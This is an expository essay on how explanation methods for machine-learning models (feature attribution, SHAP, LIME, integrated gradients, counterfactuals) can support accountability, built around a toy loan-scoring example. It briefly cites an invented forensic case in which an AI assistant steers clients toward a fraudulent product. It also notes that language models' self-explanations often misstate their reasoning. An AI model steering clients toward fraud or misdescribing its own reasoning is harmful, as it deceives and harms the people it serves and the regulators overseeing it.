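# What explanation methods for machine-learning models can disclose to support accountability

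## What accountability asks of an explanation

Explanation methods for machine-learning models give people an account of why a model produced a certain output or how it came to behave as it does. Banks use such models to score loan applicants, public agencies use them to flag benefit claims, and technology companies sell large language models, which write text and computer code. When a result harms someone, that person, a regulator or a judge may want to know the reason. The available methods address different questions and need different kinds of access to the model and the company behind it, and some of what people want to know is not in the model.

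### A model and a refused loan

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to examples, called the training data. For a lender, each example might be a past loan, with some facts about the borrower and whether the borrower repaid. The facts, such as income or the number of missed payments, are the model's input variables, or features. During training, the computer adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the function fits the examples well. The finished model then turns a new applicant's features into an output, here a risk score. A large language model follows the same pattern at a much larger scale, with text as its input and output and billions of weights.

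Suppose a model has only two features, missed payments (M) and a short credit history (H), each present or absent. A higher score means higher risk.

| | Long credit history | Short credit history (H) |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payments | 20 | 30 |
| Missed payments (M) | 30 | 70 |

The lender refuses anyone who scores above 50. One applicant has both missed payments (M) and a short history (H), so she scores 70 and is refused a loan. Either mark alone adds 10 points to the lowest score of 20, but the two together add 50, and it is far from obvious how to divide those 50 points between M and H. The threshold is not part of the model. Somebody at the lender chose it, and if they had set it at 75, she would have got the loan.

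### Actor, forum and consequences

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on European Union institutions, Bovens complained that the concept of accountability had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrow definition. He defined it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can question and judge that account, and the actor may face consequences as a result.

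The possibility of consequences matters to Bovens because it distinguishes accountability from merely providing information. He chose "consequences" over "sanctions" to include ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot formally punish anyone but still secure redress. The forum does not have to impose the consequences itself. An applicant who complains to an ombudsman has little power over the bank herself, but her complaint can prompt a more powerful body to act.

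Accountability requires more than transparency. A lender that describes its scoring model on its website becomes more transparent, but the description does not give anyone in particular a way to ask follow-up questions and expect answers. Regulators can ask such questions and expect answers. In October 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, secured data protection improvements from ten of the largest developers of foundation models, according to DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026). Foundation models are the general-purpose models on which chatbots run.

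On this definition, the lender is the accountable party in the loan case. It built or bought the model, accepted the data behind it, set the threshold and refused the loan. The score of 70 is not itself conduct, so an explanation of the score is only one piece of evidence in the account the lender owes.

Nobody owes an explanation for every decision. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017), a report by legal scholars, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, notes that explanations take time and effort. It finds that society tends to demand one when a decision has affected someone other than the decision-maker, when knowing about an error would allow some remedy, and when there is reason to suspect an error. A refused applicant may struggle to show reason for suspicion because she has seen only the refusal. But the report also accepts distrust of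 the decision-maker as grounds, if that party makes highly consequential decisions and could gain from making them badly.

### Who asks, and for what

The applicant must be able to act on the explanation. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance for organisations that use AI to make decisions about people, gives two uses for the reasons behind a decision: to challenge it, or to change one's behaviour and get a better result next time. She therefore needs to be able to check the facts, such as whether the missed payments are really hers, and find out which change would help. Detail about the algorithm may make this harder. In draft guidance of 2026, the ICO told organisations to avoid "overly-technical or complex explanations", as Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* notes.

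A regulator or auditor looks at more than a single case. In an example from Doshi-Velez and colleagues, a bank may properly rely on income, but it should not rely on income to different degrees in apparently similar cases. Some kinds of discrimination show up only in aggregate, so an explanation of one refusal cannot reveal them. The regulator therefore has to be able to get the same kind of explanation for many applicants and compare the results with the rules.

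A court examines a specific past event, and the opposing party can contest the evidence. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) sets out what a report on an AI incident needs to hold up in court. The report's method and the custody of the evidence must withstand challenge, non-specialists must be able to follow the reasoning, and the report must state its level of confidence clearly, without overstating it.

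Developers want to locate faults so that they can repair the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points out that tests from the outside can expose a failure but give little help in fixing it, beyond further training on the examples that went wrong. Unlike most recipients of an explanation, the developer is often the actor being held to account, or that actor's supplier. What it learns about its own model therefore supports accountability only once it has to answer to someone else.

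### Explaining a decision without opening the model

One way to make a model's decisions intelligible is to keep the model simple enough for a person to follow. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, calls this intrinsic interpretability. The alternative is to leave the model complex and run a separate procedure on it after training to produce a post-hoc explanation. Because it comes from a separate procedure, this explanation can be wrong about the model. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model does.

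Doshi-Velez and colleagues argue that a faithful explanation of a decision does not require exposing the full mechanism, just as nobody expects a human official to explain a decision by describing the signals in her neurons. Legal disputes generally turn on whether and how certain factors affected the outcome, and an investigator can often find that out by varying the inputs and watching the output, without learning the company's trade secrets. If the dispute is whether race played a part in a loan decision, the investigator submits the same application with only the race changed. A different outcome shows that race affected the decision, and Doshi-Velez and colleagues consider this a legally sufficient explanation. The company may then investigate internally whether bad training data or a bad algorithm was the cause.

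The report defines this idea in a testable way. Suppose the model predicts *ŷ* from an input *x*, and the explanation is a simple rule that predicts *ỹ* from the same *x*. The explanation is locally faithful if *ỹ* equals *ŷ* for the case at hand and still does when *x* changes slightly.

Suppose the lender writes to the applicant that it refused her because of her missed payments. This amounts to the rule "refuse whenever M is present". The rule and the model both give a refusal for her current application, and both give an approval if the missed payments are removed, since the score falls to 30. But if the short history is removed and the missed payments remain, the rule still gives a refusal, while the model, again at 30, approves. The letter is unfaithful in this case, and it harms her by leading her to think that waiting for her credit history to lengthen would be useless, when that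 alone would get her the loan. The rule "refuse when both missed payments and a short history are present" agrees with the model in every case. A few queries are enough to find this out, without looking at the weights.

Four queries cover every possible input to a model with two yes-or-no features, but real models have far more features. Casper and colleagues are much more sceptical about explaining a model from the outside. An auditor can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs, so the choice of queries biases the result. Many techniques that only vary inputs fail to identify causal relationships reliably, and a dishonest operator can exploit them to produce innocent-looking explanations for harmful decisions. The explanations that language models generate for their own answers also tend not to match the process that produced those answers.

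The race example in the 2017 report runs into difficulty when a lender never enters race into the model. The investigator then has nothing to change, yet the model can still reconstruct race from other data, just as shopping patterns can reveal age or gender. The report proposes collecting the sensitive attribute and using it only to test for such proxies. It also acknowledges that the method works best when everyone knows beforehand which terms will matter, which is often not the case in litigation. Its claim therefore looks secure for the narrow question of whether changing a recorded fact would have changed a particular decision, and weaker the further a question moves from the model's actual inputs.

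### Five questions

Doshi-Velez and colleagues want an explanation to answer at least one of three questions about a decision, namely what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar-looking cases were decided differently. All three concern individual decisions. If the forum also wants to examine the model and the company that made it, it will have other questions, each with its own methods for answering it.

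To indicate which inputs counted, feature attribution gives each feature a number for its share in one output. The number always depends on a baseline, which is the input or population the method compares the case with.

A counterfactual explanation states how the inputs would have to differ for the model to reach a different decision. Two short ones exist for the applicant, because removing either M or H lowers her score to 30.

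An explanation may need to identify which training data shaped the result. For example, the jump to 70 might be due to a few hundred loans that went bad in one recession. Training data attribution estimates how an output would change if the developer removed specific examples or altered their influence. A related test, membership inference, gives statistical evidence on whether a particular record was in the training data.

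How the company collected the data is a question of data provenance, the record of where the data came from, under what terms, and how the company processed them.

What computation ran inside? Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a neural network's behaviour by identifying the internal variables and calculations that produce it.

| Question | Method | Access needed | Main recipients |
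|---|---|---|---|
| Which inputs counted? | Feature attribution | Queries and a reference; weights for some versions | Affected person, regulator |
| What would have changed the result? | Counterfactual explanation | Queries | Affected person, court |
| Which training data shaped it? | Training data attribution; membership inference | Training set and usually weights; for membership inference, at least queries and the record in question | Developer, court |
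| How did the company collect the data? | Data provenance | Company records | Regulator, court |
| What computation ran inside? | Mechanistic interpretability | Weights, and the means to run the model and observe its internal values | Developer, auditor |

The literature usually describes access by colour. Casper and colleagues define black-box access, or query access, as an auditor's ability to design inputs, submit them and study the outputs. Grey-box access adds limited access to the system's internals, such as the probabilities behind each output. White-box access lets the auditor examine the whole system, including its weights and the intermediate values it computes, and train it further. Casper and colleagues add a fourth category, outside-the-box access, which covers code, documentation, training data and the results of internal tests.

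Authors disagree about what white-box access includes. Dehghantanha and Homayoun count the training data as part of it, whereas *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that white-box access typically excludes it. An auditor who claims white-box access may or may not have seen the training data, so it is safer to list exactly what the auditor could access. Outside researchers can often only query a model, while a company's own teams may see everything, as *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes.

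### What can be computed and what must be recorded

Anyone who can query the lender's model four times can learn its entire behaviour, and with the weights they could also follow its arithmetic. But neither the queries nor the weights would reveal whose loans the lender used for training, on what terms it obtained the data, who decided to leave out income, or why the threshold is 50. If nobody recorded these facts at the time, they are probably lost.

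The two kinds of fact have to be checked differently. A sceptical forum can check a computation by repeating it on the same model. To check a record, the forum has to compare documents, question the people who wrote them and look for gaps, and it depends on how honestly the company kept its files. Training data attribution needs both kinds of checking, because nobody can run the calculation unless someone has kept the training set. Membership inference computes evidence about the past, but it yields a probability and doesn't show whether anyone consented or was paid.

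Even questions about inputs depend on records. To explain last year's refusal, an investigator needs the feature values from that day and the version of the model that scored them. Mittelstadt calls this requirement traceability, since nobody can compute an explanation after the event without the right data. Doshi-Velez and colleagues observe that a doctor can often reconstruct her reasons years later, but an AI system does not automatically store information about its decisions, so its designers have to decide in advance what it will keep. Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate the risk with an invented case in which an AI assistant at a financial firm steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The regulator saves transcripts and the reported version label, then learns that the provider has already updated the model. Querying the new version does not establish what the old one did.

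The ICO's guidance draws a different distinction, between outcome-based and process-based explanations. An outcome-based explanation gives the reasons for a particular decision in plain language. A process-based explanation shows that the organisation followed good practice in designing and using the system, including what training data it collected, from where and how. The ICO wrote the guidance with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. ICO's *Part 1 The basics of explaining AI* describes the guidance as good practice, not a statutory code. A statutory code is in preparation but, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, probably won't take effect until 2027.

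Process-based explanations depend almost entirely on records. Outcome-based explanations need both records and access to the model. The applicant's counterfactuals come from running the model, but the ICO also wants organisations to clarify which input data they used for a specific decision and where those data came from, and only a log or file can show that.

How long evidence lasts does not determine who can get it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank the evidence in an AI system by how fast it disappears. Training data and the history of the training process last longest and often explain the most, but they usually stay with the developer, out of reach of the party first harmed. The full text a language model was given to produce an answer, including the operator's instructions and any retrieved documents, is among the first evidence to disappear. It is usually lost once the request ends, unless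 someone has arranged to log it.

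## Which inputs influenced a decision

Suppose the lender has kept the applicant's data and the version of the model that scored her. Her missed payments (M) and short credit history (H) together added 50 points to her score. To explain her refusal by its inputs, someone has to divide those points between the two. Feature attribution methods produce this division, or something close to it. They differ in which other cases they compare hers with and how they combine the results. Readers can easily infer more from the numbers than they support, especially from a zero.

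### Four ways to score a feature

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) identifies three techniques that these methods use: perturbing the input, computing gradients and fitting linear approximations. Researchers use the same techniques to attribute an output to training data or to a network's internal parts.

The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one feature moves slightly and the others stay fixed. Yes-or-no features have no such rate, so let *m* and *h* run from 0 (no problem) to 1 (the applicant's situation), and let the score be

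20 + 10*m* + 10*h* + 30*mh*

This formula reproduces the four scores in the lender's table. The gradient for each feature is 40 at the applicant's position, where *m* and *h* are both 1, and 10 for someone with neither problem. Gradients describe the effect of tiny changes around one case, so they need not add up to the difference between two scores. The applicant's gradients total 80, although the applicant's score differs by only 50 points from that of someone with neither problem.

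A gradient can also be zero for a feature that affects the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, even though the output would have been 0 if *x* had been 0.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a simple model that approximates the complex one for cases close to the one being explained (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016, *Why Should I Trust You?*). It first translates the case into components a person can understand, such as the presence or absence of each word in a text. It then switches random components off, queries the model on each altered version, and gives more weight to versions that resemble the original. Finally, it fits a linear formula to the weighted results, using no more than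 a fixed number of components. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. LIME needs only query access to the model. With 5,000 altered versions, explaining a prediction by a model made of 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop, while explaining one by a large image network took about ten minutes.

If an analyst applies LIME to the lender's model and weights all four possible applicants equally, M and H each get a coefficient of 25. The fitted formula then gives the refused applicant 62.5 instead of 70, because no straight-line formula can reproduce the jump that occurs when both problems are present. If the analyst concentrates the weight on the applicant's nearest neighbours, the coefficients rise towards 40 each. If the explanation is limited to one feature, LIME has to drop M or H, although the refusal depends on both.

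Integrated gradients avoid the problem of the vanishing gradient by looking at more than one point. The analyst chooses a baseline that stands for the absence of whatever needs explaining. For images this is often a black picture, and for text a vector of zeros. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline *x′* to the actual input *x*, averages each feature's gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance that the feature has moved:

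IGᵢ = (*xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x′* + α(*x* − *x′*)) / ∂*xᵢ* dα

*m* and *h* rise together from 0 to 1 between an applicant with neither problem and the refused applicant. The gradient for each is 10 + 30α, which averages 25, so M and H get 25 points each. Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 gradient calculations are enough in practice. These calculations require access to the model's gradients, which usually means having its weights.

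Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applied them to model outputs under the name SHAP. The idea is to start from the reference case, switch the features to the applicant's values one at a time, and record how much the score changes at each step. Because the order affects these changes, the method averages them over all orders. If feature M is switched first, it adds 10 points (20 to 30) and feature H then adds 40 (30 to 70). If H is switched first, it adds 10 and M then adds 40. Each feature therefore gets 25 points.

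For any number of features, the value for feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ *v*(S ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that does not contain *i*. F is the full set of features, the vertical bars count the members of a set, and *v*(S) is the model's score when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have reference values. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before *i*. With two features, the fraction is ½ for both the empty set and the set containing the other feature, so φ for M is ½(30 − 20) + ½(70 − 30) = 25.

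The number of sets doubles with each added feature, so software estimates the sum from a sample of them. Lundberg and Lee also showed that LIME's regression returns Shapley values when its weights follow a particular formula. This version, called Kernel SHAP, again needs only queries to the model and some reference data.

### What the axioms guarantee

Lundberg and Lee justify averaging over all orders of adding features with a uniqueness theorem. They require that the attributions plus the reference score equal the model's output, that absent features get zero attribution, and that a feature's attribution does not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before to every combination of other features. Given a reference, only Shapley values satisfy all three conditions.

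Integrated gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear, though integrated gradients requires the model to meet mild smoothness conditions. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the output for this case and the average output for the reference. Linear here means that the method treats separable features separately, so if a model is a sum of one function of income, one of age and so on, the attribution to income must be the same as if the income function were the whole model.

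A proof that only one explanation method satisfies a set of axioms can make that method seem more inevitable than it is. Sundararajan and colleagues compare integrated gradients and Shapley values on a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients attribute the whole output of 1 to the first number, because it is the smaller one and so sets the output. Shapley values attribute ½ to each. They concede that preferring one answer seems somewhat subjective. They also claimed originally that integrated gradients are unique, but other researchers found counterexamples and the claim had to be repaired. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give four sets of axioms that each single out integrated gradients. Because other axioms single out other methods,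 a court would still need a reason to prefer one set.

### The choice of reference

So far the refused applicant has been compared with someone who has neither problem. Here are her Shapley values against other references:

| Reference | Reference score | Points for M | Points for H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 20 | 25 | 25 |
| Short history only | 30 | 40 | 0 |
| Missed payments only | 30 | 0 | 40 |
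| Half with neither problem, half with short history only | 25 | 32.5 | 12.5 |

Every row is correct. In the second row, H gets 0 because both applicants have a short history, so it accounts for none of the difference between them. But if the refused applicant had a long history and nothing else changed, her score would drop from 70 to 30 and she would get the loan. An attribution is always relative to a comparison, so the decision can still depend on a feature that contributes nothing to that comparison.

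Even in a linear model, a feature can have a SHAP value of 0 however heavily the model weights it. Lundberg and Lee show that if the score is a weighted sum of independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. An applicant with exactly average income therefore gets 0 for income.

The reference is usually a sample of the training data, and there is more than one way to fill in the features outside S. Lundberg and Lee's definition uses values typical of people who share the applicant's other characteristics. Most software instead draws values from the sample without regard to those characteristics, because this is easier, but that can produce a person who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with thirty years of credit history. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist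 for Simple Functions*, construct a case in which two features are always equal in the real data. Somebody who changes the model only for inputs where the two features differ can alter the SHAP values without altering any real person's score. Lundberg and Lee's definition avoids impossible people, but it can give a large attribution to a feature that the model never uses, a finding from earlier work that Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) recall in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*.

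No reference is a neutral default. A regulator asking whether the lender treats people with short credit histories consistently needs a different reference from an applicant who wants to know how she differs from people who got loans. Whoever picks the reference also has some room to pick a flattering one.

### Different models with the same attribution

A second lender might also refuse anyone who scores above 50. Its model gives the same scores to applicants with neither problem (20) and with both (70), but 60 instead of 30 to anyone with just one. Whichever problem is counted first now adds 40 points and the other adds 10, so the Shapley values against someone with neither problem are again 25 and 25. Removing either problem would get the applicant a loan at the first lender, where her score would fall to 30, but not at the second, where it would fall only to 60. She cannot tell from the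 attribution whether removing one problem would be enough.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the difficulty is general. They consider someone who wants to know how a model behaves when one feature moves within a small interval around its current value, for example whether raising the applicant's income would raise or lower her score. The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the feature can vary within the interval, and at least part of the reference, even a single training example, lies outside it. Second, the model comes from a class rich enough to contain functions that behave in any chosen way inside the interval and consist of straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this. The proof covers continuous features, so it does not apply to the lenders' yes-or-no tables, although they illustrate the same effect.

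They treat the question as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis might be that the score rises with income, and the alternative that it falls. The user sees only the attribution and decides whether to reject the null hypothesis. Specificity is the probability of keeping it when it is true, and sensitivity the probability of rejecting it when the alternative is true, both taken for the worst model that fits the hypothesis. A user who ignores the model and rejects at random with probability τ achieves a specificity of 1 − τ and a sensitivity of τ, which add up to 1. The theorem states that for every method that is complete and linear,

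specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

so no way of reading the attribution can guarantee better results than guessing.

A model with a single feature shows why an attribution may not reveal how a small change in an input would affect the score. Completeness requires the feature's attribution to equal the applicant's score minus the average reference score. If income is the only feature, her risk score is 60 and the average is 40, income gets 20 points. Her score might fall steadily as income rises, or it might rise slightly just above her present income and fall further up, with the same average. Income gets 20 points in both models, but a small pay rise would lower her score in the first and increase it in the second. Changing the model only far from the applicant can produce any attribution without changing its behaviour near her. Linearity extends this construction to models with many features.

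A worst-case theorem doesn't show how often attributions go wrong, so Bilodeau and colleagues calculate an average for a simple family of one-variable models, *axⁿ* − *x*, with *a* drawn at random from a bell curve. Under their conditions, a complete and linear attribution has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time.

Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight standard datasets, made up of five tables (on wine, credit approval, chess, bacterial proteins and abalone) and three image collections. On each dataset they trained ten neural networks and picked 20 test cases. They moved individual features up and down by as much as a tenth of their range and compared what the model did with what a user would infer from the attributions. One task was to predict whether increasing or decreasing the feature raises the output, and the other was to detect whether the output is sensitive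 to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, LIME and a smoothed version of gradients did much better on some of the tables but failed on others, and no method clearly beat chance on images. The choice of baseline also changed how well integrated gradients performed, and they see no way to know the right baseline in advance without strong knowledge of the data and model.

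I expect these results to bother the applicant more than a statistician interested in the average case, since both tasks are close to what she needs to know. SHAP's numbers correctly divide up a difference from the reference, but it is an error to use them to predict the effect of a change.

### When an explanation narrows down the model

Günther and colleagues instead ask what the recipient of an explanation learns about the model. They begin with a class of models that the recipient considers possible, such as all decision trees of a certain depth. The model's output for the applicant rules out every model that would have scored her differently. The explanation then rules out those that would have produced a different explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining class is less complex than it was before the explanation. They measure this with Rademacher complexity,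 which is how well a class can fit random labels. If the remaining models can still fit random labels as well as before, the recipient has learned nothing that constrains the model's behaviour on other cases.

An explanation can pass a test of faithfulness without informing the person who receives it. The statement "The lender refused you because your score was 70" can match the model perfectly, but an applicant who already knows her score learns nothing from it.

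The results are negative for rich classes of models. Gradients are not informative if the model could be any differentiable function, because a function can have the required slope at one point and do anything very close by. This holds even for models that are nearly linear overall but have tiny, steep ripples. SHAP draws on much more of the input space, but it is not informative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. A deep enough tree can use tiny regions to fit any sample of other applicants and still produce the required SHAP values. Combining uninformative explanations of this kind does not make them informative.

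For simpler classes, the results turn positive:

- Gradients are informative for linear models, which they determine completely once the output is known, and for smooth models whose slope is bounded and cannot change too quickly.
- SHAP is informative for trees of limited depth.
- For additive models, SHAP recovers each feature's own contribution, measured from its average. But if each contribution could itself be an arbitrarily deep tree, the value at one income says nothing about neighbouring incomes, and the explanation is again uninformative.

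The developer can also add information to the explanation. A locally stable explanation includes a radius and a guarantee that explanations change only slowly within it. For models with bounded slopes, this guarantee makes otherwise uninformative gradients informative. A perfect anchor, which is a rule that holds for every case in the region it covers, is informative even for trees of unlimited depth.

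Günther and colleagues conclude that one cannot deduce "any tangible information" from current local explanations without an assurance of simplicity or local stability. They doubt that such explanations are appropriate under the EU's AI Act, whose Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. Their conclusion is fair about the rest of the model, but too strong about what can help an applicant. A counterfactual found by ordinary search also counts as uninformative for rich classes, yet it establishes for certain that one particular change would reverse the decision. Conversely, an informative explanation may omit what the applicant needs to know. If she knows that the model is a table of four scores, she can infer from the attribution of 25 and 25 that someone with neither problem scores 20 and that each problem alone gives the same score, but not whether that score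 is 30 or 60.

### Tests on trained networks

Researchers have also tested attribution methods without a theory of what a good explanation is. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested saliency maps, which show attributions as highlighted regions of an image. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and checked whether the map changed. In another, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. A map that hardly changes in these tests cannot help anyone find faults in what the network has learned.

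Plain gradients and a method called GradCAM passed, because their maps changed when the model's weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while computing the gradient, produced nearly the same maps whatever the weights were, and those maps resembled the output of an edge detector that uses no model. Integrated gradients had mixed results. The signs of the attributions changed almost at once, but the outline of a bird stayed visible after several layers had been randomized, so an analyst judging by eye could have mistaken the map for a sound explanation.

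Later work qualified these results. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods that leave the gradients unmodified do respond to randomised weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome also depends on the images. Guided backpropagation passed when the pictures contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. A method that fails the original test may therefore still be useful for some tasks. Passing shows only that the map depends on the model in some way. Nobody knows what the correct map would look like for an ordinary photograph.

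Finding a fault that nobody suspects is harder still, but Ribeiro and colleagues describe a case where LIME revealed one. A classifier separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A reader can easily see that these words have nothing to do with religion.

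That success depended on the reader recognising the problem and on the explanation being able to show it. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that LIME cannot highlight patches of an image to explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tone covers the whole image. If a medical model relied on the overall tint of one hospital's scans, highlighting patches would fail for the same reason. Direct testing does not solve this, because the tester has to name the suspect feature first. An attribution can point to a possible problem that nobody had thought of, but one that shows no suspicious feature is only weak evidence that the model is sound.

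Mothilal and Tan (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, found that LIME and SHAP often rank features differently from methods based on counterfactuals. They also found that the top-ranked features were often neither necessary (changing them could reverse the result) nor sufficient (the result stood as long as they stayed fixed). The two lenders show that an attribution need not reflect either property. Their attributions are identical, but at the first lender both problems are necessary for the refusal, while at the second either one is sufficient.

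Explanations can assign different values to the same feature without any of them being wrong, because they can be based on different comparisons. For example, a gradient of 40, a Shapley value of 25 and a Shapley value of 0 can all be accurate. But if a lender reports only "the main factors" and not the comparison used to find them, a forum cannot tell a legitimate difference from a mistake.

### Models simple enough to read

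Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that people should stop using post-hoc explanations for high-stakes decisions and instead use models that are interpretable by design. Günther and colleagues quote her description of such explanations as "misleading and often wrong". In the loan case, the lender could publish its table of four scores. Everyone could then see what each change would do, with no reference to choose and no separate explanation that might be unfaithful.

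Choosing a simple model can reduce accuracy, but the size of the loss depends on the task, and a lender can measure it by training both kinds of model on its own data. Lundberg and Lee write that complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large modern datasets, which creates a tension between accuracy and interpretability. Some findings suggest that the loss need not be large. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that gradients did better on tables than on images because the networks trained on tables had learned fairly simple functions. Günther and colleagues cite work on accurate image classifiers with low curvature, a kind of smoothness that makes gradients more informative, although a person could hardly read such a network. Measured accuracy can also overstate how well a complex model works, as the newsgroup classifier's 94% did.

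It may not be possible to replace a language model with an interpretable one. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, accepts much of Rudin's criticism but objects that "One cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree." He proposes having a Bayesian network, an explicit diagram of variables and the probabilities linking them, do the reasoning. In his example of a benefit claim, the language model extracts facts such as income and residency from the documents, the Bayesian network draws the conclusion, and an appeal can challenge a specific link in the diagram. The proposal is still a design with acknowledged gaps, above all in translating free text into the network's variables. An error at that stage would reintroduce the opacity the diagram is meant to remove.

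Leonelli also claims, too strongly, that LIME and SHAP explanations have no formal relationship to the model, so that challenging one is not challenging the model. SHAP values are exact functions of the model's outputs when software computes them fully, and a forum can check them. But they lack a reliable connection to the question an affected person usually asks.

### What an attribution can support as evidence

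An attribution can support the claim that certain features account for stated shares of the difference in score between an applicant and a named reference. For a forum to check this claim, the lender has to disclose the reference data, the method and its settings, and to preserve the model version that made the decision. A regulator comparing many applicants should require the same reference for all of them. Otherwise, differences in the attributions may come from the choice of reference rather than from how the model treats people.

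Claims about what would happen if a feature changed need more than an attribution. They are safe for a linear model whose weights are known and for an additive model whose separate functions the lender discloses. A gradient supports them for sufficiently small changes. For a shallow tree or a smooth model, an attribution narrows the possible answers but may not settle the question. A guarantee that covers all inputs near the original can support stronger claims, if someone other than the lender can verify it.

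When the question is specific, it is usually better to put it to the model directly. Two queries establish that removing either of the applicant's problems would bring her score down to 30. For continuous features, an investigator has to try many values, and Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many are enough. Suppose the output cannot change by more than *L* times the change in a feature, and the investigator wants to detect an effect of size ε somewhere in a range of width δ. With *n* random trials, their test never raises a false alarm and detects the effect with probability

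1 − (1 − 2ε/(*L*δ))ⁿ

The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. In one example with ten features, such as ten pixels where a watermark might appear, about 20,000 queries give a detection rate above 90%. A regulator with an open connection to the model could run that many, but an applicant who gets one decision by letter could not.

To prove that its model ignores postcodes, a lender would have to change the postcode in many applications, leave everything else as it was, and report how many applications it tested, which postcodes it used and how far the scores moved. A chart that gives postcode a value of zero does not prove that the model ignores it.

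## What a refused person must be told

The applicant with missed payments (M) and a short credit history (H) may not care how the 50 points are divided between them, but she wants to know what would have got her the loan. Counterfactual explanations answer this question. She has two, because removing either problem alone would have lowered her score from 70 to 30, under the lender's limit of 50. Lenders in the United States and the European Union must by law tell her something about the refusal, but it is less clear that they must tell her what would have changed it.

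### Searching for the nearest approval

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving people counterfactual explanations for automated decisions. In their example, a lender tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because she earned £30,000 and would have offered her one if she had earned £45,000. Such an explanation lists some variables with their values and gives the score the model would have returned if those values had been different and everything else the same. It describes only how the model behaves. If a model gave worse scores to people born in January, "you would have got the loan if you had been born in May" would be a correct explanation, although birth month has no bearing on repayment.

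Wachter and colleagues want explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time. The applicant's two counterfactuals suit different purposes. If the missed payments belong to someone with a similar name, she knows that correcting the record would be enough to change the decision. If they are hers, she may do better to wait until her credit history is longer.

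The search for a counterfactual resembles training in reverse, because it keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts the inputs. For a person with inputs *x* and a desired score *y′*, it looks for new inputs *x′* that solve

min over *x′*, max over λ: λ(*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

The first term is a penalty for missing the desired score, and *d* is the distance between the real person and the hypothetical one. The number λ weights the penalty relative to the distance. In practice, the software finds the best *x′* for one value of λ, then raises λ and repeats the search until the score is close enough to *y′*.

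Incomes differ by thousands of pounds and years in a job by single digits, so it makes no sense to add up the raw differences. Wachter and colleagues suggest this distance as a first choice:

*d*(*x*, *x′*) = Σₖ |*xₖ* − *x′ₖ*| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature *k*, which measures how far people typically are from the median. If half of all applicants have incomes within £8,000 of the median, a change of £8,000 counts as 1.

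Adding up absolute rather than squared differences favours explanations that change only a few features. Let *m* and *h* run from 0 to 1 again, with a score of 20 + 10*m* + 10*h* + 30*mh*, and suppose both features vary equally across the data. The applicant can bring her score down to 50 by halving *m*, by halving *h*, or by lowering both to about 0.72. The absolute changes add up to 0.5 if she changes one feature and 0.56 if she changes both, so the search changes one. The squared changes add up to 0.25 and 0.16, so a search using squared differences would change both. An applicant can follow "Halve your missed payments" more easily than an instruction to reduce two things by 28%.

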